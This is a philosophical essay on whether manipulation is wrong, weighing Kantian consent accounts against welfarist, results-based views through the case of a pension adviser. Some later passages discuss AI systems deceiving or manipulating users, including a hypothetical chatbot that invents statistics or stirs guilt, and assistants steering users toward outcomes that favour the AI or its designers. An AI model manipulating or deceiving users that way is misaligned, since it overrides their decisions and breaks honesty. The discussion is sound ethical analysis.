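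This describes manipulation well, but it doesn't yet show that manipulation is wrong. Cohen also thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a mechanism. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he counts as manipulation the non-rational ways people calm someone's insecurities to help a conversation go smoothly, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, retell Allen Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security staff throw the man out. People might well applaud this choice. Someone who thinks that operating a person like a mechanism wrongs them therefore needs a further premise about what people owe one another, and most who argue this way take it from Kant.

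Kant's Formula of Humanity requires each of us to use humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), Kleingeld explains that "humanity" here means the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination, which Kant thought distinguishes people from other animals. In a 1980 paper on the Formula, Thomas Hill found in Kant's discussion of respect the idea that people should try to reason with each other and not manipulate each other by non-rational techniques.

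The word "merely" matters because people use each other as means all the time. Maya uses the adviser to understand her pension, he uses her to earn a living, and neither has a complaint. Kant's readers disagree about what turns this ordinary use into mere use, and whether a well-meaning adviser uses his client merely as a means can depend on the answer.

### Could Maya agree to it?

One answer starts from Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. Kant says that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way. Onora O'Neill generalised the point in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), arguing that we use other people as mere means when we act on a principle to which they could not possibly consent. Her test is whether they have a real chance to accept or refuse what we are doing to them, not whether they would be pleased with the result. Christine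 Korsgaard, who defended a similar test in *The Right to Lie* (1986), argued that a person has this chance only if she knows what is going on and has some power over the proceedings.

The honest projection meets both conditions. The adviser can tell Maya that he is showing it to her because he wants her to pay 8%, and it will be just as convincing. She can check the figures, ask him to assume slower growth, or tell him she has seen enough.

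The invented figure does not, because once Maya knows enough to agree to the deception, it no longer deceives her. Korsgaard considers a lender who sees through a false promise but hands over the money anyway because he wants the borrower to have it. She argues that he has made a gift rather than accepted the false promise. Similarly, if Maya saw that the adviser had made up the figure and still went to 8%, she would be acting on her own view of her pension, not agreeing to his method.

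The guilt is a less clear case. Guilt often shrinks when a person realises that it is out of proportion, and if Maya's did, she could not knowingly go along with the method. But she might know that she has been a perfectly good mother and still feel dreadful when the adviser brings up her children. She could then say, "Go on, make me feel bad, or I'll never get round to it," and the method would still work. So the guilt fails the test only to the extent that it depends on her believing that it fairly reflects how she has treated her children.

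O'Neill and Korsgaard can object to the nagging even though it hides nothing, because Maya may have no power to stop it. If she asks the adviser to stop and he rings again the next night, she has no real chance to refuse, but if he would have stopped the first time she asked, she had that chance all along. This seems a better way to distinguish harmless from objectionable nagging than Noggle's Mistake Account, on which the difference depends entirely on Maya's state of mind when she gives in.

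The test has a problem with surprise parties. A woman whose friends lure her to a restaurant with a false story can't agree to the lure while knowing about it, but her friends hardly treat her as a tool. O'Neill answers that people must be able to consent to the fundamental principle on which others act, not to every detail. The friends are acting on the principle of giving her a happy evening, and the false story is a detail. But the adviser might likewise claim that his principle is to help clients reach their own goals, and that the invented figure was a detail of how he helped Maya.

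It is hard to find a rule about details that excuses the friends but not the adviser, because his figure gets Maya to save 8% just as their story gets the woman to the restaurant. The difference seems to be that how much to save is an important decision and Maya's to make, while the woman loses nothing by being wrong for an hour about why she is going out to dinner. So the test depends on first judging which decisions a person is entitled to make without being misled.

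Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea use a related idea in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024). They propose two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, to separate manipulative from non-manipulative influence, and a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. A measure of degree suits Maya's guilt better than a yes-or-no question about consent, since her guilt might weaken without disappearing if the adviser told her what he was doing. Dowding and Oprea give further criteria for how bad manipulation is, so for them a high degree of manipulation doesn't settle the moral question by itself.

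### Lies told for the hearer's good

In *Autonomy and Benevolent Lies* (1984), Hill asked what could be wrong with a lie that is meant to benefit the hearer and does so. He thought some of these lies infringe a right of autonomy, because the liar interferes with a decision that belongs to the hearer. The invented figure is a good example, because how much of her salary to save is up to Maya, and the adviser has tampered with the information she uses to decide.

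Other kind lies affect no decision, as when a policeman tells a father that his son died instantly. Hill appealed to the ideal of living in rational control of one's own life to explain why these lies are objectionable. Someone who lives this way is free from interference and has a realistic picture of her situation, which a comforting lie distorts. The ideal also explains why the adviser's lie remains objectionable after Maya has changed her contribution. She still has a false belief about her colleagues, and she doesn't understand how she came to be saving 8%.

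The right gives a firmer objection than the ideal to what the adviser did. A person who prefers comfortable illusions may not share the ideal, and it is then less clear that a kind lie wrongs her. The right doesn't depend on her outlook, so even if Maya cares little about facing facts, her salary is still hers to save or spend. However, the right gives no objection to a lie that affects no decision.

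### Consent that Maya actually gives

Kleingeld thinks Kant had actual consent in mind. On her reading, a person uses others merely as means if he uses them for his own ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent to being used in that way. She supports this with passages, on subjects from contract law to the employment of servants, in which Kant writes that using people without their actual consent would be using them merely as means.

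She also connects the prohibition with Kant's idea of freedom. Kant defined freedom as independence from being compelled by another person's arbitrary choice, and he contrasted it with slavery and other relations in which one person is subject to another's power. On this reading, the prohibition rules out taking power over another person and using her at one's own discretion. A master who treats a slave kindly still holds that kind of power, so the adviser isn't excused by having used his power over Maya's decision for her benefit.

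When Maya hired the adviser, she agreed to let him inform and advise her, but not to invented statistics or late-night calls. Her wish for a good pension doesn't count as consent to these methods, because her consent has to cover the particular way he uses her. On Kleingeld's reading, the nagging therefore treats Maya as a tool, as most people would expect, whether or not she could have consented to it in some other situation.

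Someone can use a consenting person merely as a means if they respect the consent for the wrong reason. Kleingeld discusses an objection by Claudia Blöser, who imagines a genocidal dictator carrying out dangerous experiments only on people who consent. Kleingeld replies that the dictator still uses the volunteers merely as means if she chooses them because they put up less resistance. By the same reasoning, an adviser who gives Maya the honest projection only because she would catch him lying uses her merely as a means, even though the information she gets is accurate. By contrast, a careful researcher does not use a test subject merely as a means if the subject's twin has tricked the researcher into believing that the subject consented. Kleingeld judges the principles on which people act, so two advisers could treat Maya in exactly the same way and only one of them use her merely as a means.

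Her definition applies only if the adviser uses Maya. Kleingeld points out that people can also violate the Formula of Humanity without using anyone. Suppose runoff from a man's mine poisons his neighbour's well. If he deliberately used her land as a dump without asking her, he used her merely as a means. If he was simply indifferent, he didn't use her, though he failed to treat her as an end. An adviser who wants nothing for himself may seem not to use Maya either.

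### Turning a person's agency against her

Massimo Renzo gives a more detailed account of how a manipulator uses someone. People who are deciding what to do try to respond to the reasons they have. According to Renzo, a manipulator intentionally makes this effort fall short by exploiting the effort itself. Drugging Maya so that she could not deliberate would also stop her from responding to her reasons, but it would not be manipulation, because a manipulator needs her to deliberate. Maya takes the figure about her colleagues seriously because she is trying to decide well, and the more carefully she works out what it implies, the more it misleads her.

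The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a description of manipulation in which the manipulator co-opts a person's practical agency, which is then "turned against itself". Renzo concludes that manipulation is a special way of using someone as a means, because the manipulator uses her capacity for rational agency, which Kant called humanity. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) makes a broader Kantian case that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, as they deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. Renzo would not say that the adviser deprives Maya of agency. This gives him a good answer to Buss's point that the target still makes her own choice. He can agree, since the adviser uses Maya's choosing.

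This account still applies to Maya even though she gained, because Renzo thinks that a person who does the right thing for the wrong reason also falls short. His example is someone persuaded to support anti-discrimination policies only because this will impress the boss. This person supports the right policies, but not because of anything that makes them right.

It is hard to say in general what makes a reason the wrong one. If Maya's employer offered to add money to her pension once she paid 8%, and she went to 8% to get it, nobody would say that the employer had led her astray. Impressing the boss seems a poor reason to support a policy against discrimination, because fairness is at stake. Almost any real benefit, though, is a respectable reason for a decision about one's own savings. The invented figure is still clearly a wrong reason, because it is false. But sleep is a real benefit,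 so if Maya gives in to the nagging to get some, it is not obvious that she does so for a wrong reason. Renzo doubts that people who create new reasons for others by changing their circumstances, as soldiers do when they shelter behind civilians, are doing the same kind of thing as people who mislead others about the reasons they have. If he is right, his account of manipulation may not apply to the late-night calls, and the objection to them has to come from elsewhere.

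### Does a well-meaning manipulator treat anyone merely as a means?

The comparison with a tool fits a con man who tricks Maya out of her savings better than it fits her adviser, who chose 8% for her sake. A natural objection is that someone who manipulates you for your own good may be treating you badly but is not treating you *merely* as a means.

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) supports this objection. Parfit holds that we treat someone merely as a means when we use her and regard her as a mere tool, ignoring her well-being and moral claims and being ready to treat her in whatever way would best achieve our aims. He imagines a parent and child trapped in collapsing wreckage with a stranger. The parent saves the child by using the stranger's body as a shield, without her consent, and the stranger loses a leg. The parent could also save her own life in a way that would destroy the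 stranger's other leg, but she thinks this would be wrong and prepares to die. Parfit holds that the parent uses the stranger but does not treat her merely as a means, because there are important things the parent refuses to do to her. Maya's adviser is far less ruthless than this parent, since his whole plan depends on what is good for Maya.

Parfit also thinks that a person can treat someone merely as a means without acting wrongly. He imagines a gangster who regards the man selling him coffee as no more than a vending machine, but who pays because stealing the coffee isn't worth the trouble. There is something wrong with the gangster's attitude, but he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. An adviser who shows Maya an honest projection purely for the commission may be like the gangster. If Parfit is right about both cases, the phrase "merely as a means" does not identify what is wrong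 with manipulation, because it applies to this adviser, who arguably doesn't wrong Maya, but not to the well-meaning liar, who arguably does.

Kleingeld can reject Parfit's account of the phrase, since on hers it does not matter how warmly the adviser feels about Maya. She would still need to show that the adviser uses Maya for ends of his own. Renzo addresses this difficulty. When I manipulate you so that you achieve a goal you want to pursue, he says, I treat your happiness as my end, but I do not treat you as a rational agent who is free to choose whether and how to pursue her ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes, and the end here is that you achieve your goal.

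The reply succeeds on one point, which is that the adviser's kindness doesn't show that he isn't using Maya. His project is to get her to 8%, and he uses her own thinking to complete it. A person can be used in a project that benefits them, as a child is when a parent tricks him into the dentist's chair.

But having an end of his own cannot be what makes the adviser's behaviour wrong. The honest adviser also wants Maya to pay 8% and also relies on her thinking to get her there, but he leaves the outcome up to her. If she studies the projection and decides that she would rather have the money now, he fails. The liar has tried to fix the evidence so that she will give the answer he wants. The account therefore depends on the word "imposing", which Renzo explains by saying that the manipulator doesn't treat the target as free to choose. That is plausible, but it is a claim about whose decision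 it is, much like Hill's right of autonomy. The comparison with a tool shows how the adviser takes over Maya's decision, but the reason he shouldn't is that the decision belongs to her.

The adviser treats Maya's judgment as an instrument and her happiness as an end. Whether this counts as treating her merely as a means depends on what Kant's formula protects. As Kleingeld explains, "humanity" refers to the capacity to set ends, not to welfare, so on Kant's own terms a person can serve Maya's happiness without treating her humanity as an end. This is enough for a Kantian, but it won't persuade someone like Parfit, who thinks that concern for a person's well-being counts in deciding whether someone is treating her as a mere tool. Renzo's reply gives him no new reason to change his mind.

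Renzo's reply is least convincing when the target has already made up her mind. In another story about Tonya and Irving from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It is odd to say that he imposes an end on her, because she set the end herself. Still, it would plausibly have been better for him to find an honest way to help. Renzo could explain this by saying it was up to Tonya whether to stand by her decision. But Irving decides much less for Tonya than the adviser decides for Maya, who had never decided to save 8%. If imposing an end is what matters, it has to come in degrees, and Irving does it only slightly.

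### Room for honest emotion

If people should reason with each other, it may seem that an honest adviser can't appeal to emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a risk of following Kant too closely, because his idea of a rational agent appears to be so intellectual that respecting such agents might mean offering them only cold arguments. That would rule out asking Maya to imagine a winter on a small pension, which most people would think is fair.

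Some Kantians do invite the objection. Hill's contrast between reasoning with people and using non-rational techniques does so if emotional appeals count as non-rational. Korsgaard goes further in *The Right to Lie*. She holds that trying to control another person's reactions by anything except an appeal to reason treats that person as a mere means. Few people could meet that standard even among friends, because, as she accepts, it applies to everyday habits such as tidying up an anecdote to get the response one wants.

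The consent test does not rule out the adviser's appeal to Maya's fear. He can tell her, "I want you to picture that winter, because I think you've been avoiding it." She can know exactly what he is doing, still feel afraid, and think the fear is reasonable. She can also ask him to stop. Renzo's account does not rule out the appeal either, at least if emotions can be responses to reasons. Being poor in old age is bad, and Maya's fear may finally make her take that into account. The inflated guilt is different, because it represents her as having failed her children when she hasn't.

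Dowding has suggested that political persuaders should not appeal to emotions they do not share, and this simple rule could also apply here. An adviser who is worried about Maya's old age may try to make her worry too, but he may not make her feel guilty if he privately thinks she has been a good mother. People can easily apply this rule to themselves, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases. A panicky adviser may sincerely share the panic he spreads, and a surgeon may be right to frighten a patient about a risk that stopped frightening the surgeon years ago. Whether the emotion fits the facts matters more than whether the persuader shares it.

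Some harmless influences on people's feelings do depend on not being explained. Buss points out that people trying to win someone's love often behave in ways aptly called manipulative, and that romance may even require this. A man who waits a day to answer a message so as not to seem too keen would spoil the effect by explaining the delay. A Kantian can reply that people who date generally know that others do this and tolerate it, so they have accepted the practice even if they can't consent to each instance. Maya has no such understanding with her financial adviser.

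## The case for judging influence by its results

Thanks to the adviser, Maya will retire on the bigger pension her own goals require. On the simplest results-based view, the adviser therefore did not wrong her, because manipulation is wrong only when, and only because, it harms its target. This view can explain what is wrong in many cases of manipulation. Manipulators usually act for their own advantage, and their targets may end up in abusive relationships, in exploitative contracts or under leaders who have weakened democratic institutions. On any view, such harm plausibly makes manipulation worse.

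Hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, presumably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, because of what it implies about people like Maya. If that view were right, the adviser would have had no moral reason to choose the honest projection over the invented figure. For critics of paternalistic nudges, showing that a nudge is good for the people it steers does not settle whether it is wrongfully manipulative.

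The plain view can be made stronger, though. It compares what actually happened to Maya with what would have happened if the adviser had left her alone. Someone who judges influence by its results can instead compare the results the adviser could expect with those he could expect from his best alternative. Suppose that, for all he knew, Maya had a large debt she had not mentioned. If he had shown her the projection, she might have noticed that it left out the debt, and they could have worked out a better rate together. The invented figure gave her no such chance. On this version, the adviser acted wrongly even though everything turned out well, much as a driver acts wrongly by speeding through a village even if he hits nobody.

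### Choosers usually know best

Cass Sunstein, who proposed nudges with Richard Thaler, has developed this kind of argument furthest. His *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Sunstein accepts that the objections people feel most strongly are about respect. He then asks what a welfarist, someone who thinks that what matters is how people's lives go, could say against manipulation.

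His answer draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that outsiders lack the knowledge to run other people's lives. Adults generally know their own circumstances and tastes better than anyone else. A manipulator lacks this knowledge, yet he interferes with how they use it. Choosing to manipulate is also a bad sign, since someone who had Maya's interests at heart could have given her the facts. Manipulation therefore tends to leave people worse off, and a self-interested manipulator resembles a thief, who takes something from a person without her real consent.

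Sunstein imagines a manipulator like an idealised parent, who cares only about the welfare of the people he manipulates, knows everything he needs to know and never makes a mistake. He argues that welfarists should celebrate such a person, though if people know they are being manipulated and dislike it, their dislike counts as a loss. On welfarist grounds, then, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that generally works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is informed and well-meaning. Sunstein adds that a well-meaning person might not persuade because time is short, or because the chooser is a child or very ill. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets may also save many lives that a plain statement of the facts would not.

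Knowledge is more evenly divided between Maya and her adviser than this argument suggests. He knows more about how pension funds grow, but she knows more about how much she would mind being short of money now and whether she hopes to stop work early. Mill's claim that ordinary people know vastly more about their own affairs than outsiders do is more convincing about what they want than about how to get it. But this division of knowledge strengthens the welfarist case for the honest projection, which lets Maya combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. The invented figure makes her weigh what she knows against something false. A welfarist can object to the lie on this ground without appealing to autonomy.

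The objection concerns risk, however, and in Maya's case the risk did not materialize. A welfarist who wants to point to an actual loss has to look for it in her feelings. Sunstein says manipulation often involves "a justified sense of ex post betrayal", and Maya may well feel betrayed if she learns about the figure. But if only experiences count toward welfare, the adviser can avoid this loss by keeping his secret. The word "justified" is also a problem for a welfarist who holds this view. If Maya would be right to feel betrayed, the adviser has already done something that warrants the feeling, even if she never has it.

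Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, argues that welfarists and Kantians should both be prepared to endorse a moral right against manipulation, though on very different grounds. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* repeats the welfarist argument that manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake, and who probably know more, with those of outsiders who probably know less. Welfarists and Kantians can therefore agree about con men and most everyday manipulators, but not about cases where the outsider knows better, as Maya's adviser did about her contribution rate.

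Some welfarists think that outsiders often know better. Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, argues that people overrate their autonomy, since others manipulate them all the time. He says that when well-intentioned people hold back out of misplaced respect for autonomy, they leave the public to be manipulated by people with worse intentions. He concludes that "we need to be more willing to manipulate for the good", and that scepticism about people's deliberation is the more respectful approach. Sunstein and Shafir could agree about what matters and still disagree about most cases, because they disagree about how well people choose when left alone. That is a factual question, and the answer probably differs for pensions, cigarettes and marriage.

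### Definitions that mention results

Other writers include results in the definition of manipulation. The psychologist Jonathan Baron (not the philosopher Marcia Baron) proposed this as a correction to Sunstein in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016). He distinguishes good reflection from bad. Good reflection serves a person's goals and is actively open-minded, which means roughly that she looks for reasons against the option she favours as well as for it. He argues that manipulation is bad because it is designed to prevent such reflection or the choice that would result from it.

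This correction matters when a salesman sees that a customer has fallen for a car and gives him ten more reasons to buy it. The customer thinks hard about all ten, so the salesman seems to engage his capacity for deliberation, and it is not obvious that this is manipulation in Sunstein's sense. On Baron's view it may well be manipulation, because reflection that only bolsters a favourite option does not protect the customer from a bad purchase.

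Maya's adviser is harder to classify. He did not prevent the choice she would have made after good reflection, which was 8%. He may have prevented the reflection itself by giving her a false reason to stop thinking. But if reflection is valuable because it helps people achieve their goals, it is unclear what Maya lost by reflecting less. Baron also wants a clearer distinction between good and bad manipulation, and a welfarist could count the adviser's lie as good manipulation.

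Like Noggle, Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds that this must happen in ways that typically do not serve the person's interests, or probably do not in the case at hand. Sunstein objects that this wrongly excludes influence that is good for the target, since someone can manipulate you into buying a car that you end up enjoying very much.

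Barnhill can reply that her definition says "typically". False beliefs about money typically don't serve people's interests, so the adviser can count as manipulating Maya even though she gained. On this reading, the definition depends on how a kind of influence usually turns out, which makes it similar to Sunstein's rule of thumb. But Maya's belief also belongs to a narrower kind, false beliefs that make people save more when they are saving too little, and those are usually good for the people who hold them. Without a rule for choosing between the two descriptions, Barnhill's clause does not settle whether the adviser manipulated Maya.

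In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Christian Tarsney (2024) thinks AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. He worries that language models could deceive and manipulate on an unprecedented scale, and that future systems might do so for their own ends. He proposes judging an AI system's statements by their effect on the people who receive them. A statement is deceptive if it leads them away from what they would believe under better conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from what they would choose under those conditions.

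Suppose a chatbot gives Maya the invented figure. By Tarsney's test it does not manipulate her, because it leads her towards the 8% she would have chosen under better conditions. It does deceive her, because she would not believe the figure about her colleagues if she could check it. The test therefore gives a reason to object to the lie, but the reason concerns her beliefs and not her choice. It gives less reason to object to a chatbot that stirs up her guilt. That chatbot would deceive her only if she formed a belief she would reject under better conditions, such as that she has been a bad mother, and she might feel guilty without forming one.

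*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a particularly salient form of AI manipulation, in which an assistant subverts users' rational deliberation in a non-transparent way that could reasonably be expected to produce unequal outcomes, in favour of the AI, its designers or a third party. This combines a condition about reasoning with one about results, and the second concerns who benefits more rather than whether the user is harmed. A pension chatbot that used guilt to raise Maya's contribution could leave her better off and still meet the description, if the fund that built it could expect to gain more from the change than she did.

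### Three effect criteria

Anyone who judges influence by its results has to decide which results to measure. The main candidates are how accurate a person's beliefs become, how good her decisions are and how well her life goes.

To measure belief accuracy, researchers can ask a person how probable she thinks each of several statements is, once before someone tries to influence her and once afterwards, and then check which statements are true. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 to grade weather forecasts:

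B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of statements, pᵢ is the probability she gives to statement i, and oᵢ is 1 if that statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a person who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. She also has no incentive to exaggerate. If her real degree of belief in a statement is p and she reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p. The effect criterion is the improvement:

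ΔB = B(before) − B(after)

If ΔB is positive, the influence has made her beliefs more accurate. A true statement can make beliefs less accurate, as in an example of Sunstein's. Officials announce that people who skip some precaution will triple their chance of dying from heart disease, when the chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Suppose a listener used to think it 20% likely that skipping the precaution would add more than 1 in 1,000 to her risk, and now thinks it 60% likely. Her score on that claim worsens from 0.04 to 0.36, so ΔB is −0.32, although the officials said nothing false. The result depends on which statements are on the list. If researchers had asked her only whether skipping the precaution raises the risk at all, her score would probably have improved.

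Decision quality is the fit between a person's choice and her own goals. Let u(x) be a number for how well option x serves those goals. The quality of her choice is then:

Q = (u(chosen) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

Q is 1 if she takes the best option available and 0 if she takes the worst. The effect criterion is the change that the influence brings about:

ΔQ = Q(after) − Q(before)

Sunstein describes how, after the Federal Reserve introduced a new rule, American banks urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, which was expensive. Suppose a customer wants only to keep her yearly costs down. The protection would cost her $200, linking her account to her savings $20, and doing neither nothing. If she would have done neither but the bank's message makes her sign up for the protection, Q falls from 1 to 0. If she links her savings instead, Q is 0.9.

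Choosing which goals to use is harder than doing this calculation, because influence can change them. In Mele's example, a professor named Beth is brainwashed into having the values of a devoted scholar, and by those values her later choices may be excellent. Researchers who use the goals a person has afterwards would therefore give brainwashing a high score. If they use a person's earlier goals, they will mark her down when a good argument has convinced her to care about something new. Baron and Tarsney suggest asking what she would choose after good reflection or under better conditions. That standard is more sensible, but a questionnaire can't measure it directly.

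The welfare criterion compares people who received the influence with similar people who did not:

ΔW = mean W(influenced) − mean W(uninfluenced)

W can be any measure of well-being, such as health or satisfaction with life. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, chance is the only other explanation for a difference between them. But some people can end up worse off even when the average rises. If a campaign raises the well-being of 90 people by 2 points each and lowers that of 10 others by 8 points each, the average gain is 1 point. Sunstein makes a related point about advertising, which may manipulate some of its audience while prompting others to think. Nobody can observe how a particular person who saw the campaign would have fared without it, so the criterion is better for judging campaigns than for judging what one adviser did to Maya.

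The three criteria can also conflict. A comforting lie to a dying patient may raise W while making her beliefs less accurate, and if it leads her to put off writing a will, it may lower Q as well. So anyone who judges influence by its results has to decide which criterion matters most, and that requires a moral view that does not come from the measurements.

### Why regulators and researchers like these criteria

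Regulators and researchers can use any of these criteria without deciding what autonomy is or whether an influence bypassed someone's reasoning. Officials often have to act before philosophers agree on which nudges are manipulative. A bank and its critics may never agree on whether "don't lose your protection" insults the customer's judgment, but both can check what customers paid.

Sunstein thinks that the law rarely deals with manipulation as such because it takes so many forms, and that the costs of regulating it would generally far exceed the benefits. He prefers to focus on the worst cases, and in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) he proposes starting with bans on particular practices. Results help to identify which practices to ban. Sunstein cites the legal scholar Richard Craswell, who treats advertisements as potentially dangerous products. Craswell argues that advertisers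 should take reasonable steps to keep consumers from harm, but that regulators should not fault them if any further change would have left consumers worse off. This is a better way to judge advertisements by their effects, because it compares each one with the available alternatives.

Researchers who study AI have another reason to judge influence by its results, because people dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. The traditional definition of lying or deceiving requires an intention to mislead. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) instead defines deception as manipulating an agent by inducing false beliefs, whether or not the system intended this. The paper acknowledges that this definition covers more than people ordinarily mean by deception. It extends to hallucination, in which a model produces false statements without any strategy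 behind them. This breadth may not matter much for protecting users, since a false dosage is dangerous whatever produced it, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether a user has been wronged.

These criteria still depend on philosophical assumptions. Judging decision quality requires some account of which goals are really a person's own, which is one of the questions that theories of autonomy try to answer. Judging welfare requires an account of what makes a life go well, and if being in charge of one's own decisions is part of a good life, then measuring welfare includes measuring autonomy.

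### Counting lost autonomy as a bad result

Many welfarists would welcome that conclusion because it lets them answer the process objection. They can agree that the adviser damaged Maya's autonomy and count that damage among the bad results of what he did. Sunstein notes that a conception of welfare can include autonomy and dignity, but does not pursue the point. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) leaves open whether dignity is part of welfare or an independent value, but insists that nobody can understand what is wrong with manipulation while ignoring dignity.

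Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) models an economy that contains highly capable AI systems and writes a person's welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is the goods she consumes, r is her autonomy-related rights, and s is the institutions that govern such things as delegation and manipulation. Perrier gives two reasons for including r and s. The first is that people value autonomy for its own sake. The second is that how much a person benefits from something depends on whether she chose it freely and without distortion, so satisfying a preference that someone induced in her is worth less than satisfying one she formed herself. On this view, Maya's 8% is worth less to her if she reached it through the invented figure than if she reached it through the projection, even though the pension is the same size.

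A simple version of the tally shows how much this achieves. Let G be Maya's gain from the higher contribution, A the autonomy she loses, and w the weight that autonomy deserves. The value of what the adviser does is then:

V = G − wA

If he uses the projection, A is 0 and V equals G. If he uses the invented figure, V is lower by wA, so he ought to use the projection. If he has no honest way to get her to 8%, he may lie only if G is greater than wA. People who think manipulation is pro tanto wrong would make the same judgments. The tally also improves on a welfarism that counts only experiences, since A stays the same even if Maya never finds out.

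Still, a loss is not the same as a wrong. Maya could have suffered the same loss by misreading the staff newsletter, so the tally faces the same difficulty as Noggle's Mistake Account. A defender of the tally can say that A is larger when another person causes the distortion, because being under someone else's control is worse than being unlucky. This is plausible, but he then has to judge how the adviser treated Maya in order to fill in the tally. He also gives up some of the appeal of effect criteria, since A is much harder to check than a bank charge.

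### One person against five

A tally and a rule against manipulation agree about what Maya's adviser should have done, but they disagree about a different case. Suppose the adviser's colleague, Dan, is about to use an invented figure to manipulate five clients, whose pensions will be equally good whether or not he does so. The adviser can stop Dan only by telling Maya a false story that will make her complain about him to the firm. Maya will be no worse off for complaining, except that she will have been manipulated, and each of the six would lose the same amount of autonomy by being manipulated.

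If the adviser manipulates Maya, he does wA of damage and prevents 5wA. The balance is 4wA in favour of manipulating her, so judged by results he may do it, and he must if he is required to bring about the best result. Giving autonomy more weight, with a larger w, only increases that balance. Counting autonomy as a result, however heavily, therefore differs from holding that the adviser owes it to Maya not to manipulate her. On the second view, he has a duty to her about his own conduct, and he cannot satisfy it by reducing the total amount of manipulation. Robert Nozick called such duties side constraints, because they limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including preventing others from breaching the same duty.

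Most people who object to what the adviser did to Maya would probably also object to his using her to stop Dan. If so, they cannot be objecting only to the amount of autonomy she loses, since five other people stand to lose just as much. They think the adviser has a stronger reason not to lie to a client himself than to prevent Dan from lying to one.

A results theorist can accept the verdict that the adviser should tell Maya one false story to spare Dan's five clients. If he refuses, she might ask him to explain himself to the clients, each of whom will suffer exactly what Maya would have suffered. If manipulation is bad because of what it does to people, it seems strange to forbid the act that leaves the fewest people suffering it. This reply has force. To answer it, a defender of the constraint has to identify something about the adviser's relation to Maya that is missing from his relation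 to Dan's clients. Describing again how bad manipulation is for its target won't help, because the clients suffer the same harm.

Another reply is to let the tally depend on who is acting. The adviser might count his own manipulation of Maya as more than five times as bad, for him, as Dan's manipulation of anyone else. The tally then matches the constraint. But suppose the adviser knows he will manipulate five clients himself next month unless he manipulates Maya today. To match the constraint here, the weights must also depend on time, so that what he does now counts for more than what he will do later. The results theorist is then adjusting the numbers to fit a verdict she reached in some other way. Outsiders couldn't check the numbers either, because nothing they could measure in Maya would show that her loss is five times as bad for one adviser as for another.

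Sunstein's idea of a heuristic suggests a more practical answer. Real advisers can only guess whether a lie will prevent five others. If an adviser is certain to manipulate Maya and has a probability q of stopping Dan, lying gives the better expected result whenever 5q is greater than 1, so he needs to be only slightly more than 20% confident. To avoid such a permissive result, the results theorist has to count further harms. Clients stop trusting advisers who make exceptions, an adviser who has lied once in a good cause will find it easier to do so again, and people who tell themselves that they are preventing something worse are often wrong. An adviser who never manipulates his clients may therefore cause less manipulation over a career than one who does the calculation each time.

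This is a good reason for real advisers to follow the rule, but it does not apply to the case described, in which the adviser knows that his lie will work and will have no further effects. If he should still refuse to lie, the reason cannot be that refusing has better results. A results theorist may reply that we should not put much trust in intuitions about a case so unlike real ones, but her opponent can say the same about the case of the all-knowing manipulator whom welfarists are supposed to praise.

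Shafir's complaint about well-meaning people who hold back concerns influence that is meant to help the people influenced, unlike the adviser's lie, though the two may look alike. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets to counteract seductive advertising influences the same smokers it hopes to protect. Many of them want to stop, and some would agree to the pictures if asked. The adviser uses Maya for the sake of five strangers, and Maya has no such reason to agree. A person could accept the cigarette warnings and still think the adviser may not lie to Maya.

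Few people think the constraint holds however many people would otherwise be harmed, which also supports the results theorist. If Irving may manipulate Tonya to save a city, then preventing enough harm to others can justify manipulating someone, although Tonya has made herself a target in a way that Maya has not. A defender of the constraint who would let the adviser lie to Maya to prevent a disaster, but not to protect five clients, has to say roughly where the line falls and why. The results theorist avoids this problem because she applies the same sum to five clients and to a city. Perrier's model offers a possible compromise. It treats some rights as tradable and others as protected, and it holds the protected ones fixed when comparing outcomes. If the right against manipulation were protected, nobody could justify infringing Maya's by pointing to Dan's clients, and results would decide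 only among the remaining options. But the model does not determine which rights are protected, so a welfarist who protects this one needs a reason that does not come from comparing results.

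## The case that neither lost autonomy nor harm explains the wrong

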